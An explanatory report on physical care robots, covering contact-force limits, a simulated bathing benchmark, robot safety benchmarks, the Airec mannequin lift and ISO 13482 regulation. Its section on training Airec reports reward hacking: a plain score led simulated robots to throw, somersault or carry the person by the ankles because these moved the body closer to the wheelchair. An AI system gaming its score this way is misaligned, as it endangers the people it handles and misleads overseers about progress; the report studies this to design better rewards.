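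The sensor's sampling rate also matters. The Magdeburg team took 100 readings a second for a slow squeeze and 10,000 a second for an impact. Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded clinicians with gloves that took ten readings a second, which is enough to follow a washing stroke but could miss the peak force when a stiff hand hits a pinned forearm.

Padding on a measuring device can make a robot's contacts seem gentler than they are. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), researchers covered a certified device with foam and pressed a robot against it. The force averaged 98 N against a limit of 140 N, and they estimated that it would have been about 20% higher, or 117 N, without the foam. They judged both averages safe, but the higher one had a standard deviation of 53 N, so if the forces followed a bell curve, about one contact in three would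 have exceeded the limit. Testers need to know the share of contacts over the limit as well as the average.

A robot can also apply the right total force but distribute it badly. When Lakshmipathy and colleagues corrected their robot's washing strokes by touch, the controller matched only the sum of the readings from the glove's 65 pads, and the distribution across the pads still differed from the clinician's.

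Neither the gloves nor ISO's method deals with shear, the sideways drag that tears fragile skin, although washing consists almost entirely of sliding. The gloves cannot separate shear from a straight push, and ISO excludes friction and shearing from its method's scope. ISO also excludes medical and consumer robots, though it allows testers to use the method for them. Suitable sensors exist, since the one in the Magdeburg pendulum recorded force in all three directions.

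### Calibrating a simulated body

Bench tests are slow, and a learned policy may need hundreds of trials. A simulator can run them, but its forces are only as good as its model of flesh. He and colleagues, whose bathing benchmark appeared in September 2026, built a simulated person with a rigid skeleton, joints that move when something pushes them, and soft shells around the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. Springs and dampers attach each shell to the bone:

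f = K × φ + D × (rate of change of φ)

where φ is how far the shell has shifted from its resting place on the bone, and K and D set how strongly the attachment resists the shift and its speed. A push therefore dents the flesh first, then reaches the bone and may turn the joint.

To tune the model, the team pressed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a soft, jointed medical training manikin. They recorded the force at each depth, repeated the pushes in the simulator, and adjusted the simulated flesh until the two force curves agreed. They did not press the upper arm, and used the forearm's settings for it instead. They also did not measure how the surface recovers after a push, which matters for repeated strokes over the same spot.

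If the test body's flesh were too soft or too stiff, the contact forces would be wrong too. For example, a stiff robot that misjudges depth by 3 cm might push with 15 N on one body, but it would push with 20 N on a body twice as stiff. The stiffness of a manikin's vinyl or foam may differ from that of human flesh by at least a factor of two.

### The bathing benchmark

The benchmark has seven tasks: touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, touching and scrubbing the upper arm, and touching and scrubbing the abdomen. The simulated person lies on their back on a nursing bed, with one arm at a slightly different angle each time. Instructions are short, such as "gently touch the right forearm". Each method is tested from 20 starting positions per task, for a total of 140 runs. The method receives colour and depth images and what software can extract from them. Only the scoring program can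 access the simulator's true positions and forces.

The gates are the discounted pain-onset limits, 35 N on the arm and 21 N on the abdomen. He and colleagues compared three methods:

- **A scripted method with a language model.** Ordinary image software finds the body part in one picture taken at the start, scripts generate a few possible movements, and the language model chooses among them. The robot does not look again.
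- **VoxPoser.** Language and vision models mark a three-dimensional map of the scene with places to go and places to avoid, and the robot follows the map.
- **π0.5.** The team used a public version of this VLA, trained for the same type of robot arm, without retraining it on care tasks.

| | Scripted method | VoxPoser | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.9% | 27.9% | 0.7% |
| Safety-gated success | 56.4% | 27.9% | 0% |
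| Forearm, 60 runs: reached / finished | 57 / 54 | 57 / 20 | 0 / 1 |
| Upper arm, 40 runs: reached / finished | 37 / 25 | 34 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
| Abdomen, 40 runs: reached / finished | 39 / 23 | 30 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Median peak force | 19.5 N | 1.5 N | 15.4 N, all on the wrong body part |

The scripted method failed by pressing too hard. Its force went over the gate in 23 of the 102 runs it finished, and in 36 of all 140 runs. Its median peak force was below both gates, so a tester who looked only at the typical run would have missed the problem. The method takes one picture and then follows a script, so it cannot detect that the arm has moved or that it is pushing too deep.

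VoxPoser almost never pressed too hard, but it rarely completed the task. In the forearm runs, it reached the forearm 95% of the time and finished the task a third of the time. On simple touches it reached the right place about as reliably as the scripted method, but scrubbing and pushing mostly failed, and in 68 of its 101 failures the robot made too little progress. Its map still rewards caution after the hand touches the skin. He and colleagues suggest switching to a different goal at contact, such as a distance to slide.

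π0.5 went to the wrong place. In 106 runs it never touched the person, and in 30 it touched a body part that nobody had asked it to touch. The single run that the ordinary scoring accepted as a success was also on the wrong body part. The robot was in motion almost the whole time, so someone watching might have thought it was busy washing.

Bending a joint too far can also hurt an arm, and the benchmark recorded how close the push came to the simulated person's joint limits. In the median forearm push, all three methods took a joint to its limit or a fraction of a degree past it. The joint may simply have started near its limit, but the safety gate doesn't check joint limits, so a run that bent an elbow too far could still pass.

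### How hard a wash needs to be

A gate sets a maximum, but washing also needs a minimum, and nursing researchers have estimated one. Konya, Nishiya and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum wiping pressure and number of wipes that can remove dirt*, smeared lipstick and iodine on the forearms of 50 adults and wiped them with disposable towels at different pressures. Three wipes at 5–10 mmHg removed at least 80% of the dirt. The team recommends 10–20 mmHg, about as hard as gentle stroking. They also cite a study of older patients in which three wipes at 23–25 mmHg, the pressure nurses routinely use, weakened the skin barrier more than wipes at 12–14 mmHg.

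The gentler range, 10–20 mmHg, seems to suit fragile skin. *Effects of bed baths with weak wiping pressure* (Shishido and Yano, 2026) reports no lasting damage to the skin barrier the day after the arms and lower legs of 27 hospital patients with heart disease, whose average age was 83, were wiped at this pressure. However, the study tested only one bath and excluded people with skin disease.

The table converts these pressures to newtons so they can be compared with the benchmark. One mmHg is about 0.013 N/cm², and the conversion assumes a 50 cm² sponge that presses evenly.

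| Pressure | Force on the sponge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 mmHg | 3–7 N | Removes most dirt in three wipes |
| 10–20 mmHg | 7–13 N | No lasting damage to older patients' skin |
| 23–25 mmHg | 15–17 N | Weakens older patients' skin barrier |
| 53 mmHg | 35 N | Harder than nurses ordinarily wipe |

VoxPoser's median of 1.5 N would amount to about 2 mmHg, probably too little to clean anything. The scripted method's 19.5 N would be 29 mmHg, which is within the gate but too rough for daily use on older skin. Both figures are peaks, so the average pressure over a stroke would be lower. The benchmark contains no dirt, so it cannot show whether a scrub cleaned the skin. A better test of washing would require the force to stay between about 7 and 13 N for most of the stroke and treat 35 N as a limit for accidents.

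### Moving the gate

The gate for a body region is

gate = discount factor × pain-onset limit

For the abdomen, the Magdeburg limit is 60 N and the factor is 0.35, so the gate is 21 N. A robot that scrubs the abdomen with a peak force of 25 N would fail, but it would pass with any factor above about 0.42 (25/60). On the forearm, where the limit is 100 N, the same force passes with any factor above 0.25.

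He and colleagues rescored every run with factors from 0.20 to 1.00. The table shows their results for all seven tasks alongside the abdomen gate. The last two columns show an estimate of how many healthy people would feel slight pain if a robot pressed on their abdomen as hard as the gate allows.

| Factor | Abdomen gate | Scripted method, safety-gated success | VoxPoser | Men in pain at the gate | Women in pain at the gate |
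|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 N | 35.0% | 27.9% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.35 | 21 N | 56.4% | 27.9% | 11% | 38% |
| 0.70 | 42 N | 71.4% | 27.9% | 48% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 60 N | 72.1% | 27.9% | 72% | 93% |

The scripted method's score doubles over this range, although the robot's behaviour is identical in every row. At a factor of 1.00, the gate removes one of the scripted method's 102 successes, and at 0.20 it removes 53. VoxPoser's score stays the same because its successful runs never came near a gate, and π0.5 stays at zero. He and colleagues note that the methods' ranking never changes. But at 0.20 the scripted method leads by only 10 runs in 140, a gap that chance could explain. A developer who reports one safety-gated score should therefore report the factor with it, and preferably the scores across the whole range.

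The pain estimates come from curves that Behrens and colleagues fitted to their measurements. For a slow squeeze on the abdomen with a foam disc 3 cm across, their figures reduce to

share in pain = 1 / (1 + (M/F)^2.9)

where F is the force and M is the force at which half the group feels pain, about 43 N for men and 25 N for women. At 21 N, (25/21)^2.9 is about 1.66, and 1/2.66 is 38%. Only 13 of the 41 volunteers in this group were women, so their column is rough. Even so, a gate that its makers call conservative would hurt more than a third of healthy women slightly if a robot used all of it.

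The 60 N limit looks a little high. Behrens and colleagues meant it for a group that is 70% men, but their published curve gives about 53 N for that mix and 62 N for men alone. Using 53 N would lower the abdomen gate to 18.5 N.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The simulated person is limp and does not flinch, tense or pull away. The benchmark covers one scene and three body regions, and 20 runs per task are too few to estimate how often rare, severe pushes would occur. He and colleagues did not systematically study how the springs and dampers between flesh and bone affect the results.

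Each region also has a single gate, although pain limits can change within a few centimetres. In the Magdeburg table, the limit is 100 N over the muscle at the top of the arm and 70 N over the upper-arm bone. With the same factor, the gate would drop from 35 N to 24.5 N as the sponge slid from muscle to bone. The gate also doesn't account for contact area, so 20 N through a sponge and 20 N through the edge of a gripper both pass.

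π0.5's result shows what happens when someone gives an off-the-shelf VLA a care task. It doesn't show what the model could learn. Retraining made a large difference in another benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, though retraining for care would need the recordings that are so scarce.

### Success and safety on other tasks

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tests robot arms in simulation on household tasks, some of them close to people. It counts a run as unsafe if the robot touches a protected object, lets a carried object touch one, or squeezes something delicate, such as a person's hand, with more than a set force. Only the force at right angles to the surface counts, so dragging again goes unmeasured. Any violation ends the run as a failure, so the success rate already counts only safe successes. The separate collision rate shows the difference between success and safety.

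The team retrained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. π0.5 did best overall, succeeding in 83% to 89% of runs that involved working with a simulated person and in 51% to 59% of runs where it had to steer around a hand holding an object. In the hardest hand tasks, with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. In the other 39% or so, it failed without colliding, usually because it hesitated until time ran out, got its arm stuck or went for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner given the true positions succeeded without a collision in 87.0% of runs, so most of the tasks were possible.

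In a separate comparison, π0.5 without retraining succeeded in 0.7% of runs, the same rate as in the bathing benchmark, and collided in 75.7%. After retraining on demonstrations without obstacles, it succeeded in 18.7% of runs but still collided in 60.3%. Demonstrations of washing an arm would presumably not teach a robot to avoid a drip line unless they included one.

Collisions can also rise while success barely changes. When the team rearranged the objects on a table, the retrained π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. Moving the furniture around a bed in a care home could likewise increase collisions with little change in the success rate.

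*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) scores success and safety separately on 97 simulated tabletop tasks. It sorts the tasks by when safety should first change what the robot does. Before the task, the hazard is already there, as when a bottle rests on the can that the robot has to move. During the task, the robot may knock something over or carry a heavy object above a fragile one. Afterwards, it may leave an object where it will fall, so the simulator runs for another five seconds once the goal is met. Human reviewers who watched 240 runs mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which caught 98.8% of the runs they called unsafe.

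The team tested π0.5 and three other recent models (GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3) without retraining them for these tasks. The table shows the average results for the four models.

| When the danger arises | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task (27 tasks) | 30.5% | 3.8% |
| During the task (40 tasks) | 34.8% | 17.1% |
| After the task (30 tasks) | 35.2% | 5.6% |
| All 97 tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% |

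About seven in ten successful runs were unsafe. The best model, Cosmos3, succeeded in 52.2% of runs but did so safely in only 15.1% of all runs. GR00T had the fewest violations after the task, but it completed only about a tenth of its runs, so it rarely got far enough to leave anything unstable. Low violation rates and low contact forces, such as VoxPoser's, mean little unless the success rate is also reported.

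SafeStage has no people in it, so its figures cannot predict how often a care robot would hurt someone, but its three moments apply to care. A person's arm may be resting on the pillow the robot is about to pull away, the robot's elbow may catch a tube while its hand washes, and the person's clean arm may be left hanging over the edge of the bed. The bathing benchmark's safety gate would miss all three problems because it checks only whether the robot finished on the right body part and stayed under the force limit.

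A general reminder to work safely raised the models' safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%. When Luo and colleagues spelled out the precaution, such as moving the bottle before the can, task success fell to 22.0% and safe success to 5.9%. Carers should therefore not rely on instructions like "mind the drip line" to make a robot safer.

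## Trying a full lift from bed to wheelchair on a mannequin

Moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair is a severe test of whether a robot that recognises a body can also handle it. The robot has to push up with at least the person's weight, and if something goes wrong it cannot just let go, the way a robot washing a forearm can take its sponge off the skin.

### Why a body is hard to hold

A person lying in bed does not move as one piece. If a robot lifts only the shoulders, the hips stay on the mattress, the trunk folds and the head may drop back. To carry someone in its arms, the robot has to slide one arm behind the back and the other under the thighs, between the body and the mattress, where a camera cannot see them. As the hips and knees bend, weight shifts from one arm to the other and the loose limbs swing.

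*Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a robot rolling a patient over. It attributes the difficulty to limbs the robot cannot control, intermittent contact with the surroundings, and the wide range of body shapes. *Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Robots Using Tactile Feedback* (Mukai, 2012) notes that the same person also lies a little differently each time and may move during the lift.

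Mukai led the work on lifting robots at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and his team began by visiting a care home. Each carer looked after about five people who spent the day in bed. Moving five people to and from three meals and a snack requires 40 transfers a day. More than half of the carers had back pain.

### RI-MAN, RIBA and Robear

RIKEN's first lifting robot, RI-MAN, used touch sensors across its body to adjust its movements. *Whole Body Manipulation Using Tactile Information* (Onishi, Odashima and colleagues, 2008) reports that it could hold a dummy weighing up to 18 kg. According to Mukai, the dummy had to be in a preset position relative to the robot, and RI-MAN was not strong, safe or adaptable enough to lift people.

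Its successor, RIBA, did lift people. According to RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009), it could move someone weighing up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back, but a carer worked alongside it throughout. Mukai thought it was almost impossible at the time for a robot to do this alone in a realistic setting, partly because cameras could not reliably locate a clothed person in changing light. He wanted RIBA to replace one of the two or three carers who usually share a lift. The robot would use cameras to get roughly into place, and a carer would then guide its arms by pressing on them. In *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA*, Mukai, Hirano and colleagues (2011) used the same touch sensors both to detect the operator's instructions and to correct the robot's movements. A carer also did parts of the lift,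 such as raising the legs, and adjusted for the person's height.

RIBA-II could lift an 80 kg person from bedding on the floor, according to RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011). Sensors on one side of its arms measured the force between robot and patient, and sensors on the other side let the operator steer the robot. 凤凰网 describes the lift as independent, which does not fit a robot with operator controls in its arms.

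Robear was the last of the series. According to RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), it weighed 140 kg, down from RIBA-II's 230 kg, and had legs that extended during a lift to stop it tipping over and joints that yielded when pushed. No care facility was using a robot of this kind at the time. The research centre closed a month later, ending the project at RIKEN.

In the RIBA lifts, the carer saw how the person was lying and decided where the robot's arms should go, supplying judgement that vision systems lack. Without a carer, that judgement must come from the robot or from the people who prepare the scene for it.

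### Training a robot to lift by score

*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind this November's laboratory lift. Its robot, Airec (AIREC to its makers, for "AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care"), has 35 independent movements, including 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands and three in the wheeled base. The simulated person has 15 joints and a body made of spheres and cylinders.

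The team trained the robot by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out movements in a simulator and gradually favours those that score higher. It ran 2,048 simulated copies of the scene at once, and training a good policy took about an hour on one graphics card. Copying a human operator had not worked, because when an expert steered the robot by moving a puppet version of it, the mannequin kept slipping faster than the expert could react.

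For comparison, the team trained a version with a plainer score. This version tracked the robot's hands but not the rest of its arms or its chest, and it earned points for moving the person closer to the wheelchair. The team trained it five times from different random starts on the harder task, with the wheelchair further away and an obstacle in between. Only one run succeeded. Two threw the person into the air, one carried them upside down by the ankles, and one turned them through a full somersault. With the wheelchair nearby, the plain version typically threw the person, dropped them into the robot's other hand, or lifted them by one thigh or the head.

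The score rewarded all of these movements because they brought the body closer to the wheelchair. Someone who saw only a graph of the distance to the goal could have mistaken several of them for progress.

The full method added three things to the score.

The first, Sparse Interaction Edges, pairs each of eight points on the robot (its base, chest, upper arms, forearms and hands) with one of five points on the person (the shoulders, thighs and waist). The hands are paired with the person's left shoulder and thigh, and the arms with the right shoulder and thigh. The score rises as the points in each pair get closer, so the robot learns to use its whole arms. The designers chose pairs they expected to make the lift more comfortable.

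The second addition, Interaction Gated Transport, pays for moving the person only while the robot stays close to them. It multiplies the transport score by

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

where d is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands or forearms and their partner points, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. With k at 0.05 m, a value chosen here for illustration, a distance of 20 cm gives a gate of 0.88, and 50 cm gives 0.02. A robot that throws the person soon earns almost nothing for the flight.

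The third, the Hinted Object Path, is a curved route from the bed to the chair, with 100 waypoints for the person's body to pass in order. The body passes a waypoint when it comes within 25 cm of it. Without this route, the score rewards heading straight for the goal, even when an obstacle is in the way. During training, the robot first followed the whole route and later moved away from that route as it found a better one.

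The team first added the parts one at a time in a simpler task, putting a large ball in a raised box. With the plain score, the robot pushed the ball with one hand. With the paired points added, it lifted the ball in both arms but then threw it. With the gate, it held on but drove the ball into the side of the box, and with the route, it carried the ball over the edge. The team did not add the parts one by one for the human lift, so it is less clear how much each contributed there. With all three, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

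The score still has no term for how hard the robot presses on the person. The gate measures only closeness, so a crushing hold would pass it as easily as a gentle one. The robot also earns nothing for supporting the head, which is not among the five points on the body.

Miller and colleagues also tested how well training carried over to different bodies. A single policy worked for simulated people weighing 11 to 33 kg, and training across heights from 115 to 180 cm also succeeded in most cases. The shortest people started with their feet on the robot's hand, and the tallest barely fitted the compact Japanese wheelchair. To imitate spasms, the simulator also pushed the person's chest with 300 to 500 N at random, about three times a second. After training under these pushes, the robot held the person more tightly, with a hand over the left shoulder and the body drawn towards its chest. This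 guards against a fall but probably also puts more pressure on the skin, which the study did not measure.

### The test on a real mannequin

For the full lift, the team built a replica bedroom with a hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. The mannequin was a PVC medical training model, 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, dressed in jeans and a jumper. The team tied its wrists and knees loosely together, which removed much of the problem of swinging limbs. They tried two wheelchair positions, one facing the head of the bed and the other at the foot, facing away. Both required the robot to carry the mannequin and turn it by 90 degrees.

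Airec lifted the mannequin, carried it to the wheelchair, put it down and withdrew its arms without anyone touching the robot or the mannequin. As far as the team knows, no humanoid had done this before without a carer's help.

The real robot replayed a recording of the simulated lift open-loop, meaning it did not correct its movements as it went. The team therefore had to put the bed, wheelchair and mannequin where the simulation had them. The simulated robot had corrected its movements using exact positions for the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. The test shows that Airec's body can carry out the movement, but not whether Airec would find a person's thighs under a blanket or react if they slid.

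Even with the scene matched, the same recording did not always produce the same result. Miller and colleagues report failures alongside the successes but give no counts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. They present the lift as proof that the learned movement is physically possible and say it is not a full validation.

Several problems appeared only when the team moved from the simulator to the bedroom. The real robot's motors responded differently from the simulated ones, and the difference grew as the robot moved faster, so the team replayed the movement at a third of its original speed.

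Another problem was that the wheelchair was fixed in place in the simulator, and the trained robot pushed hard against it to help get the person into the seat. The simulated result looked fine because the chair couldn't move, but the same push would have tipped a real wheelchair over, possibly with someone half in it. The team solved this by enlarging the chair's outline in the simulator, so the robot learned to stay clear of it. Testers who record only the forces on the person would miss this fault, so in simulated lifts they should also log the forces on the bed, the chair and anything else that might move.

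The team could not solve a third problem. Airec stops automatically when a joint exceeds its rated torque or strays too far from its commanded position. This happened often while the robot was lowering the mannequin, because supporting the weight and placing it precisely pushed several joints close to their limits. The 45 cm seat height made this worse, since the robot had to compromise between holding the mannequin securely and keeping its own balance. If the robot were lowering a person, such a stop could leave them wedged against an armrest.

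### How strong the shoulders need to be

Miller and colleagues estimate the torque needed to hold a 50 kg person half a metre in front of the robot. Torque is weight multiplied by distance. Each arm weighs 25 kg, and a kilogram weighs about 10 N, so each shoulder needs

(50 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 375 N·m

Airec's shoulder motors are rated at 220 N·m. The calculation puts the person's whole weight on each shoulder. If the two arms shared that weight equally, each would hold 25 kg plus its own weight, and the torque at each shoulder would be 250 N·m, still above the rating. The table repeats both calculations for other weights.

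| Weight of the person | One shoulder carries everything | Two shoulders share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg (the mannequin) | 200 N·m | 163 N·m |
| 35 kg | 300 N·m | 213 N·m |
| 40 kg | 325 N·m | 225 N·m |
| 50 kg | 375 N·m | 250 N·m |
| 120 kg | 725 N·m | 425 N·m |

Equal sharing between the arms is consistent with the robot's stated maximum load of about 35 kg. In practice, the arm behind the back would carry more than half the load, because the head and trunk weigh more than the legs, so the estimate understates the torque on that arm. However, it also overstates the torque by placing the arm's own weight half a metre from the shoulder. If that weight acts 25 cm from the shoulder, a shared load of 50 kg needs about 190 N·m, which is within the rating. Neither calculation includes the extra torque needed to speed up, slow down or catch a person who slips.

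Most people who need lifting are heavier than this mannequin. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposed scheme for certifying healthcare robots, sets requirements for wheelchair transfers of patients weighing 40 to 120 kg, though it has not been used to evaluate any robot. The mannequin weighed well under half as much as the lightest patient in that range. It was also lighter than RI-MAN's dummy, and RIBA had lifted a 61 kg person 17 years earlier. Airec improves on the older robots by working without a carer, but it has yet to match their strength.

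Stronger motors exist, and Miller and colleagues regard this barrier as an engineering problem. But stronger motors usually make an arm heavier, and so more dangerous in a collision. The team considers safety the more fundamental barrier, because nothing guarantees that a typical neural network will keep the robot's movements safe when the situation changes slightly. They say future versions must have touch sensing over the robot's whole body.

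### What a mannequin cannot show

A heavier mannequin would test the motors, but it would still behave differently from a person. Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues measured part of the difference in *Handling Comparison between a Human and a Patient Simulator* (2021). A nurse stood on a force-measuring platform and moved an 80.5 kg person up the bed five times, each time turning them first towards her and then away. She did the same with an 80 kg rescue dummy.

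| | Turning towards the nurse | Turning away from the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Average force, person | 51.7 N | 39.2 N |
| Average force, dummy | 66.6 N | 107.6 N |
| Dummy compared with person | 1.28 times | 2.74 times |

The peak forces were also about 1.2 and 1.6 times higher with the dummy. Since the weights were nearly identical, the difference must come from how the two bodies bend, slide and roll. Kowalski and colleagues suggest giving dummies better joints or making them lighter. Their study covers one nurse and one task, and they warn that other tasks could give quite different results.

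Although the dummy was harder to turn than a person in this task, a person won't necessarily be easier for a robot to move. The dummy never did anything unexpected, and the experiment measured only forces.

The mannequin's joints moved realistically but only passively, with no muscle tone or spasms. The random pushes in Airec's training acted on the chest, whereas a spasm bends or straightens the person's joints from inside and can push against several of the robot's contacts at once.

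A PVC mannequin also doesn't react with fear. A person being lifted off a bed by a robot may grab the rail, clutch the robot's arm or try to sit up, and each of these shifts their weight. A person with dementia may not understand what is happening even after an explanation.

A mannequin also cannot feel pain. It could carry force sensors, but their readings would not show that an arthritic shoulder hurts at an angle another shoulder tolerates. Without sensors, a lift that wrenched a joint would look much the same on film as a gentle one.

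Skin is the last of the four. Airec's mannequin wore jeans, and plastic does not tear or bruise. The 15 kg mannequin also produces only a quarter of the pressure that a 60 kg adult would on the same two padded forearms, and that is too little to close the skin's smallest blood vessels.

Mukai had RIBA lift ten healthy adults while he recorded the electrical activity of their muscles and asked how comfortable they were. People being carried use their own muscles to hold themselves in position, and this effort can't be measured on a mannequin. Changing the angles of the robot's joints and adding a support under the person's bottom appeared to reduce the effort and improve comfort. Mukai regarded the results as provisional and planned to recruit more people. His ethics committee allowed only healthy adults, so the trials included none of the people the robot was meant to help.

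It still makes sense to start with a mannequin, because dropping one does little harm. A robot that drops a 15 kg mannequin in a prepared room is not ready to lift a person. A successful lift only justifies a harder test, using a mannequin with realistic weight, sensors on its body and limbs that swing freely.

### A humanoid or a hoist

Care homes already use hoists to lift people. A carer fits a sling under the person, attaches it to a lifting arm and raises them. The sling spreads the person's weight over a wide area, and a frame carries it. The carer decides where the sling goes and watches the person's face. Accidents do happen with hoists, but a hoist's task is narrow enough that a manufacturer can test it thousands of times at full weight.

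Kowalski and colleagues point out that hoists take time, mostly serve for moving people in and out of bed, and do little to keep patients mobile. Miller and colleagues cite staff shortages and time pressure as reasons why carers still lift by hand. In estimates that Kowalski and colleagues quote, moving someone from bed to chair in the ordinary way compresses the carer's lowest spinal disc with 5.1 kN on average. Better technique cuts this to 3.7 kN, and small aids to 3.1 kN. The 3.1 kN load is below the recommended limit for a woman of 20 (4.1 kN) but well above the limit for a woman over 60 (1.8 kN), so older carers still need a machine to take the weight.

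*A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) presents a special-purpose machine with only two driven movements. It can be used in place of several kinds of lift, to help people stand up or to transfer those who cannot stand. Several Chinese companies sell dedicated transfer devices, according to 凤凰网.

Miller and colleagues argue that one mobile humanoid could use the same sensing and control for many care tasks, so engineers would not have to start again for each one. It could also go with a person to places that hoists do not reach, such as rough ground or an aircraft cabin. The programme that funds Airec aims to have a robot change a nappy by 2030, and a hoist is little use for that job. A humanoid might make people more independent too, since a person who needs a carer for every transfer can only get up when a carer is free.

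Other researchers doubt that the human form deserves so much effort. The roboticist Aude Billard published *Should humanoid robots in every household really be a top priority?* in *Science* in 2026. Miller and colleagues cite it in arguing that physical care is more urgent than the household chores that dominate the field. Their argument supports building care robots, but does not by itself justify giving them a human shape. In *Responsible Humanoids* (2026), Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues warn that roboticists can be tempted to believe that society should have more robots, including very human-like ones.

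Special-purpose machines are well ahead at the transfer itself. They carry adults every day, while Airec has moved a 15 kg mannequin an unstated number of times. Using one general machine for several tasks also saves less than it seems to. Software may carry over from lifting to washing, but the evidence of safety does not, because each task has its own contacts, forces and ways to fail. A machine with two driven movements is also far easier to check than one with 35. The humanoid would have a real advantage if it could do several of these jobs reliably for the same person.

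Another option is for a robot arm beside the bed to do the heavy pushing while a carer stays in charge. Kowalski and colleagues tried this with an arm rated to lift only 7 kg. It pressed on the upper arm of the 80 kg dummy and slid the dummy about 10 cm sideways in all eight attempts. Sliding a body takes much less force than lifting it, but the robot applies that force at one spot. The team measured the torque in the robot's joints but did not report the force on the dummy's arm. If friction with the bed came to even a fifth of the dummy's weight, the push was about 157 N, which is more than the 150 N that ISO allows on a factory worker's upper arm.

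## Standards and laws the robot must meet

Before selling a robot that lifts people the way Airec lifted its mannequin, a company has to establish whether the robot is a medical device, a machine or a consumer product. Depending on the answer, the company may need clinical evidence and an outside inspector, or it may only have to sign a declaration that its own checks are complete.

### One robot, several legal classes

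Regulators classify a care robot mainly by the purpose its maker states on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. In the EU, equipment is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or ease a disease, or to compensate for an injury or disability. The American definition is similar. Neither definition depends on the hardware, so the same lifting robot can be classified differently if its maker states a different purpose.

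| Stated purpose | Likely class in the EU | Likely class in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting people who cannot stand because of illness or disability | Medical device, which must also meet some machinery rules | Medical device |
| Helping care-home staff move residents | Open to argument | Open to argument |
| Carrying laundry and trays | Machine | Workplace equipment or consumer product |
| Picking up a healthy baby at home | Machine and consumer product | Consumer product |

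Some products have moved into the medical device class. The SNOO bassinet was sold for years as a consumer product before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2023 as a medical device that keeps babies on their backs. The Japanese company Cyberdyne makes HAL, a powered suit that helps the wearer move. According to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, HAL received a certificate in 2013 under a draft of ISO's care-robot standard. Two years later, the health ministry approved a version as a medical device for patients with certain nerve and muscle diseases.

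A company cannot avoid the medical rules just by leaving the word "patient" off the packaging, because regulators also look at what its advertising shows. But a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to use vague phrases such as "helps staff move residents". The regulatory classes also do not depend on how fragile the person is. A robot that picked up a healthy newborn at home could probably be sold without any clinical evidence, because the newborn has no disease or disability.

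### ISO 13482 as a procedure

The main safety standard for care robots outside medicine is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types of robot. The testing company TÜV Rheinland defines them in a brochure. Mobile servant robots travel around to do things for people, such as handling objects. Physical assistant robots supplement a person's own abilities, and person carrier robots take people to a destination. Airec would be a physical assistant while helping someone sit up and a person carrier while taking them to a wheelchair.

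The standard is mostly a procedure. Take a bed-bath robot whose elbow could trap a person's hand against the bed rail. The maker has to do the following:

1. List the hazards, and judge how severe and how likely each one is. A crushed hand goes on the list.
2. Remove hazards by design where possible. A slimmer elbow might always leave a gap of 100 mm, the usual minimum for a hand in ISO's standard on crushing.
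3. Add protective functions for the hazards that remain. Touch-sensitive skin on the elbow could make the arm stop and back away.
4. Test whether the design and the protective functions work.
5. Warn users about the remaining risks. The manual might tell carers to lower the bed rail before a wash.

The order matters, because a maker may not settle for a warning about a trap that a slimmer elbow would have removed.

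Protective functions can fail too, so the maker has to work out how reliable each one must be. This depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. A related standard, ISO 13849, grades reliability in five levels from a to e. A function at level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 500 robots each wash people for four hours a day, they run for 730,000 hours a year, so the fleet should average less than one such failure a year. A person who cannot pull their hand away has less chance of avoiding harm, so many people in care need a higher level than factory workers do.

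Under ISO's companion document on test methods, the manufacturer also chooses the tests and their settings, based on its own risk assessment. If that assessment omits a hazard, such as the camera locating the arm 3 cm too far away, no test for it follows.

The 2014 edition gives no general pain or injury limits for collisions. ISO noted at the time that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed. It published force limits for robot contact with factory workers two years later.

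### The revision leaves out robots that carry people

ISO has been revising the standard for several years. *ISO/PWI 13482*, a notice of the project from the British standards body BSI, explains why. The market for service robots was young in 2014, and the standard's writers had little real-world experience to go on. They paid too little attention to hazards specific to each type of robot, and some requirements did not reflect which parts robot makers could buy. The revision was to draw on what manufacturers had learned from certification.

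National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered a final draft for approval in July 2025, and its catalogue still listed that draft as awaiting approval in June 2026. In August 2026 the testing company Intertek advertised a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, about an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026". That suggests the new edition was out or close to it, but ISO does not appear to have confirmed publication. Until it does, the 2014 edition is safer to cite.

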